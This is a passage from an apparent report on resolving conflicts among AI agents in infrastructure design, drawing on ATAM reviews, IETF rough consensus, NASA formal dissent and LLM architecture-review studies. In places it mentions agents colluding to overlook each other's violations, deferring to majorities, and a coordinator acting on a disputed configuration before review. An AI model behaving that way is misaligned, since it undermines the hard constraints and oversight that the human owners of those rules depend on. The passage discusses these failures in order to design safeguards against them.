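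Khan and colleagues tested MACOG on IaC-Eval, a set of infrastructure tasks. With GPT-5, it scored 74.02%, compared with 54.90% when the model worked alone with similar solved examples and 35.83% when it revised its answer after reading error messages. They then removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.02% | – |
| DevOps test environment | 56.93% | −17.09 |
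| Security Prover | 61.45% | −12.57 |
| Restriction to valid Terraform | 64.89% | −9.13 |
| Reviewer | 66.72% | −7.30 |
| Provider Harmonizer | 70.37% | −3.65 |
| Cost and Capacity Planner | 71.08% | −2.94 |
| Memory Curator | 72.17% | −1.85 |

These figures need caution because the caption of the paper's main results table describes the MACOG column as "placeholder values", and that column includes the 74.02% used as the baseline for the removals. The paper also gives no margins of error for the individual scores.

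If the figures are right, trying out a deployment and checking it against security policies help far more than the cost check. Khan and colleagues suggest that the cost check would matter more on tasks with more budget limits. The experiment doesn't measure how well the system handles conflicts between security and cost, because removing an agent shows only how much its checks contributed to the overall score. When the requirements cannot all be met, MACOG is designed to stop after a set number of attempts and report the smallest set of unsatisfied requirements. Someone else must then decide which of those to change.

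## How human design reviews handle objections

Engineering organisations have procedures for handling conflicts between specialists' requirements. Three of the best documented come from software architecture, internet standards and spaceflight.

### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) is a review of a software design, usually held before anyone builds it. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) argues that specialists who analyse their own concerns separately will miss the places where improving one quality makes another worse. The method brings them together to look for those places.

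The project manager first explains what the system is for, and the architect explains the design. An evaluation team then helps them turn vague goals into scenarios, each describing an event and an observable or measurable response. In one example, a remote user requests a report over the web at peak time and receives it within five seconds. A requirement that the design be "modifiable and robust" is too vague to use because no test could show that a design fails it.

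The team arranges the scenarios in a utility tree, which branches from the system's overall usefulness into qualities such as security and performance, then into narrower concerns, and finally into scenarios. Each scenario gets two ratings of high, medium or low, one for its importance and one for how hard it will be to achieve. Kazman and colleagues use only three grades because they found that people could not reliably make finer distinctions. In their example, stakeholders first named security and ease of modification as the main concerns, but building the tree showed that performance and availability were important too.

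The evaluators then question the architect about the parts of the design that affect the most important scenarios. They look for sensitivity points, which are properties of the design that a quality depends on heavily. If a property is a sensitivity point for several qualities, it is also a tradeoff point. For example, the strength of encryption is a tradeoff point if confidential messages have to arrive by a deadline, because stronger encryption improves security but takes more processing time.

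The team records its conclusions as risks and non-risks. A risk is a decision that may cause problems, or an important one that nobody has made yet. A non-risk is a sound decision, recorded with the assumptions it depends on. If an assumption changes, somebody has to justify the decision again.

Finally, a larger group of stakeholders proposes more scenarios, including extreme ones such as losing half the servers. The group votes on which scenarios matter most, and the evaluators test the design against those.

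### Reviewing the choice of inspection

A utility tree for the payment service might contain these scenarios:

| Concern | Scenario | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security: access | Someone on the open internet tries to reach the service and cannot. | High | Low |
| Security: inspection | A malicious request passes through inspection before it reaches the service. | High | Medium |
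| Performance: latency | A user makes a payment at the busiest time, with a delay of at most 40 milliseconds. | High | Medium |
| Cost: monthly bill | The bill arrives and is at most $9,000. | High | High |

With two regions and private access, inspection is a tradeoff point because the choice affects three of the four scenarios. Leaving inspection out breaks Security's rule, dedicated equipment exceeds the budget, and shared equipment adds the most delay. The review might record the latency of shared inspection as a non-risk, on the assumption that the equipment adds no more than 15 milliseconds, the most it can add to the 25 milliseconds of two regions without exceeding the limit. If Networking later reports a delay of 20 milliseconds, as in the collusion example, the report contradicts the recorded assumption, so somebody must measure the delay and review the decision.

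ATAM is most useful for uncovering constraints that nobody raises. A stakeholder might propose a scenario in which attackers take over another service on the shared inspection equipment. This would give Security a reason to look up its rule about other services, and Networking a reason to mention the old marketing website. The reviewers would then record shared inspection as a risk.

The method's questions can also reveal that a stated requirement is only a preference. For a car that must unlock its doors within one second, Kazman and colleagues suggest asking whether that is a hard deadline and what would happen if the car missed it. Asking the same questions about dedicated inspection would show that no rule requires it.

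The vote on scenarios could still leave out a specialist's concern. Each stakeholder gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, and may put them all on one scenario. In a review of a vehicle-dispatching system, the stakeholders proposed more than 30 scenarios, and the fifth most popular received 12 votes. With 31 scenarios, each person would have had ten votes, so a specialist voting alone could not have put a scenario into the top five. The team does, however, compare the vote with the utility tree and must explain any differences. For the payment service, it would be safer to examine every scenario that expresses a hard constraint, regardless of the vote.

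ATAM identifies risks but does not determine what to do about them. The evaluators may suggest remedies, but the method does not require this. The ratings also do not distinguish hard constraints from preferences, since a very important preference and a legal requirement would both be rated high.

The evidence that ATAM works comes mostly from its developers' experience. Kazman and colleagues report that reviews clarified requirements and improved communication, but they do not compare reviewed designs with similar designs that had no review. The time required is clearer, typically one day with a small group and, after a break of several weeks, two days with a larger one. A review can involve three to 50 stakeholders.

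### Rough consensus at the IETF

An ATAM review can end with a list of risks, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has to settle on one design. It has no formal members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. Requiring unanimity would let one stubborn person block any decision. IETF working groups instead look for rough consensus, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains.

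Under rough consensus, a group must address every objection but does not have to accommodate it. Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be simpler. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and consider Y too risky because it is untested. The group can choose X even if the engineer is still unhappy.

The group's chair decides whether the others have really considered the objection. The chair also has to check that the result still meets the work's technical requirements. An objector can appeal the chair's decision, and a technical error is always a valid reason for an appeal.

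Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of asking whether everyone is happy with it. This separates real problems from matters of taste. In the payment service, Security would prefer dedicated inspection and could live with shared inspection if the equipment met its rules, but Security could not live with public access.

Resnick also warns against two kinds of false agreement. In capitulation, people who still see a serious problem give up because they are tired of arguing. In horse-trading, two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal. The group still has to answer the objections in both cases, even if nobody wants to discuss them any more. These rules address deference and the kind of collusion in which agents overlook each other's violations.

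The chair judges rough consensus by whether objections have been answered, not by how many people are on each side. If 100 people support a protocol and five object that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody answers the objection. But if a few experts have already answered an objection, and the objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat it, the chair can still declare rough consensus. An organisation could apply the same rule to agents, so that ten copies of the cost agent repeating one argument would count no more than a single copy.

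Working groups sometimes take informal polls in meetings by having people hum for or against a proposal, so that the result feels less like a vote. The hum is supposed to show the chair where to start the discussion. Resnick advises chairs who already sense agreement to ask for objections instead of taking a poll, because a large visible majority can discourage people from raising concerns. Language-model agents often give way to majorities too, so their coordinator might ask for objections before revealing how many agents support a proposal.

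Hard constraints need stronger protection than a considered answer to an objection. Suppose Security objects to public access, and the other agents reply that they understand the danger but think saving $1,000 a month is worth the risk. They have addressed the objection, but only the head of security can waive the rule. The chair's check on technical requirements would protect Security if the chair knows which requirements are hard.

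Rough consensus takes patience, and Resnick acknowledges that it can be extremely difficult when large factions disagree. He says experience has shown that voting encourages manipulation, ignores important minority views and produces worse designs, but he gives no measurements. He also complains that many IETF groups had begun to let the majority win, so groups do not follow the principle automatically. Resnick's draft was controversial. Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing it, although he considered the discussion valuable and wanted Resnick to keep working on the ideas.

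### Technical authority and formal dissent at NASA

At the IETF, objectors depend heavily on the chair's judgment. NASA gives some specialists formal authority that comes from outside the project they review. The procedure described here comes from NASA (2024), a directive on managing spaceflight projects that was in effect until December 2025.

Project managers are responsible for a mission's goals, budget and schedule. Separate organisations are responsible for engineering, safety and health standards, and they appoint technical authorities to represent those standards on projects. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that projects do not fund these posts, which makes it harder for a project manager to pressure the people who hold them. The separation is incomplete because the project manager has to agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority.

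Only the organisation that set a requirement may waive it, unless it has formally delegated this power. It must consult the other organisations that helped establish the requirement and get the agreement of those with a substantial interest in it. A waiver request needs a justification and a risk assessment. Engineering authorities may not waive non-technical requirements that managers have set. By the same rule, the payment service's head of security could allow public access, but increasing the budget would be up to the finance department, which could not waive inspection.

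When a NASA team makes a decision, each member can agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that somebody considers important enough for higher management to review. It then goes through four steps:

1. The dissenter documents the objection and informs at least two levels of management above the original decision.
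2. If there is time, both sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. A representative of each side approves it.
3. The next level of management makes a decision. The dissenter receives it in writing, and it goes into the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal to successively higher levels, up to the head of NASA.

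In urgent cases, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.

The joint statement helps keep an objection from being weakened as it moves up the organisation. Like the structured handoffs described earlier, it preserves the exact requirement, but the objector must also approve the wording. In the payment service, Security would not approve a statement that an exception was "pending" when nobody had requested one. The procedure also helps reduce deference, since an objector can take the matter to higher management without first persuading the team.

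When a technical authority at NASA dissents, the project manager may "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues if this seems best for the project, but must inform the next level of both management and the technical authority. Deny-overrides, by contrast, blocks a configuration as soon as one policy denies it. NASA's rule prevents a dissent from causing a deadlock, but the disputed decision can take effect before anyone has reviewed it.

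This would be dangerous if the payment service's coordinator made the service public while the head of security was still reading the objection. An organisation could instead let the agents continue only with work that breaks no hard constraint and is easy to undo, such as setting up the second region while the dispute over access continues.

### Concerns about Starliner

NASA already had procedures for dissent when it flew two astronauts on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024. Several thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and NASA returned the capsule without its crew in September. The astronauts, whose mission was planned to last eight days, came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

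According to Aerospace America, an investigation released in February 2026 found that NASA's desire for two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing the design, poor leadership and cultural problems. Jared Isaacman, NASA's head, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware.

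Isaacman also said that investigations into problems on Starliner's earlier flights had often stopped before finding the root cause, with engineers either applying a fix or accepting the problem as an unexplained anomaly. An accepted anomaly resembles the weakened constraints in agents' handoffs, because the problem remains on record but no longer prevents the next flight.

Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees a similarity between the Starliner failure and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Roberto studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues and found that NASA's culture and team dynamics had made it difficult for technical experts to express dissent or share bad news.

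These findings show that NASA overrode technical concerns despite having a formal dissent procedure. They do not establish whether any engineer filed a formal dissent over Starliner, so how well the procedure works when people use it remains unknown. A better test would track how often people file dissents, how often management changes its decision, and how the disputed designs perform afterwards.

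### Architecture reviews by language models

Researchers have begun to use language models for some of this work. Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, gave Microsoft Copilot the ATAM exercises of nine student groups. They discarded two groups' exercises because the scenarios were poor or unclear. For most of the others, Copilot found more risks and tradeoffs than the students had. In one case, it listed six tradeoffs where the students had listed one.

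The longer lists were not necessarily better. Some of Copilot's tradeoffs involved cost or usability, which the instructors had told the students to ignore. Capilla and colleagues did not check how serious the extra risks were or whether the tradeoffs were accurate. Inexperienced students are also a low standard of comparison.

*Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) went further and divided the review among four agents. The Customer answers questions about the system and its constraints. The Manager turns business goals into scenarios, the Architect analyses the design, and the Evaluation Team identifies risks and tradeoffs. The agents communicate only through a shared record, which each of them reads and updates, and ordinary software selects which agent goes next.

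An agent can use the record to block another agent's proposal. If the Manager proposes a scenario in which the system must stay available during major updates, the Architect checks whether the design can do this. If it cannot, the Architect writes a rejection in the record. The software then sends the scenario back to the Manager for revision, so the Manager cannot simply ignore the objection.

Kakran and colleagues tested the system on 18 published ATAM reviews and 21 reviews that used a related method. Two of the researchers rated the results from 1 to 5. Completeness measured how many of the critical risks and sensitivity points in the original human review the agents had found. The table gives the results for ATAM:

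| Model | Relevance | Completeness | Conciseness | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 140 seconds |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 196 seconds |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 291 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives scores of 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but no single model achieved both. The 3.9 for completeness seems to come from Claude on the other review method, where it also scored only 3.9 for relevance.

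The agents found many valid points but were poor at judging which ones mattered. They often listed minor problems, such as mismatched software components, alongside serious structural ones. Occasionally they found something the human reviewers had not included. In a review of a military simulation called Wargame 2000, for example, Claude proposed a scenario about the time and cost of realistic missile simulations.

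Kakran and colleagues estimate that a human ATAM review takes three to four person-weeks and costs $5,000 to $10,000, while their most expensive automated run cost about $0.40. At that price, an organisation could repeat the automated review every time a configuration changed. But people would still have to sort the results, and the estimate does not include that work.

The test also left out much of what makes a human review slow. The agents received clean summaries of published case studies, often including the constraints and the stakeholders' first ideas for scenarios. Real reviewers must gather this information from incomplete documents and from people who may disagree. The Customer agent could answer only from the material it had, so it could not reveal an unwritten requirement as a real customer might. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether agents would discover Security's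 rule on shared equipment if it were missing from the documents.

### Shared blind spots and responsibility

Human stakeholders bring different knowledge and experience to a review. But in each of Kakran and colleagues' set-ups, the same model seems to have played all four roles, so if one agent failed to question an assumption, the others could easily miss it too. They tried to create disagreement by telling the Architect to be defensive and the Evaluation Team to be sceptical, but did not test whether this helped. In the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, assigning roles like these had no detectable effect on failures.

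Shared blind spots would also weaken rough consensus. If the coordinator runs on the same model as the other agents, it may accept a bad answer to an objection, just as they did. An organisation could use a different model for the coordinator, but a person should still review any answer that would override a hard constraint.

Agents may have an advantage over people in raising objections because they have no careers to protect. NASA's directive forbids suppressing dissent or retaliating against dissenters, both of which employees may have good reason to fear. But an agent also loses nothing by filing a hundred objections, whereas NASA intends formal dissent for infrequent cases. An agent's formal dissent should therefore have to cite a written rule, as with the minority reports described earlier.

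The same lack of personal consequences makes an agent's approval less meaningful. An engineer who signs off on a design may have to explain the decision after an accident and could lose a job or a professional licence, while a security agent that approves public access faces no such risk. Each hard constraint therefore needs a named person who answers for it. Kakran and colleagues also leave the final recommendations to a human architect, partly because the agents do not know the company's budget or what its teams can do.

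Independence from the project is easier to transfer to AI agents. They have no salaries, so the closest equivalent to NASA's separate funding is control over their instructions. If the team launching the payment service can edit the security agent's system prompt, it can weaken the agent's objections before the negotiation starts. The security department should control that prompt and the documents the agent consults, and the project team should not be able to change either.
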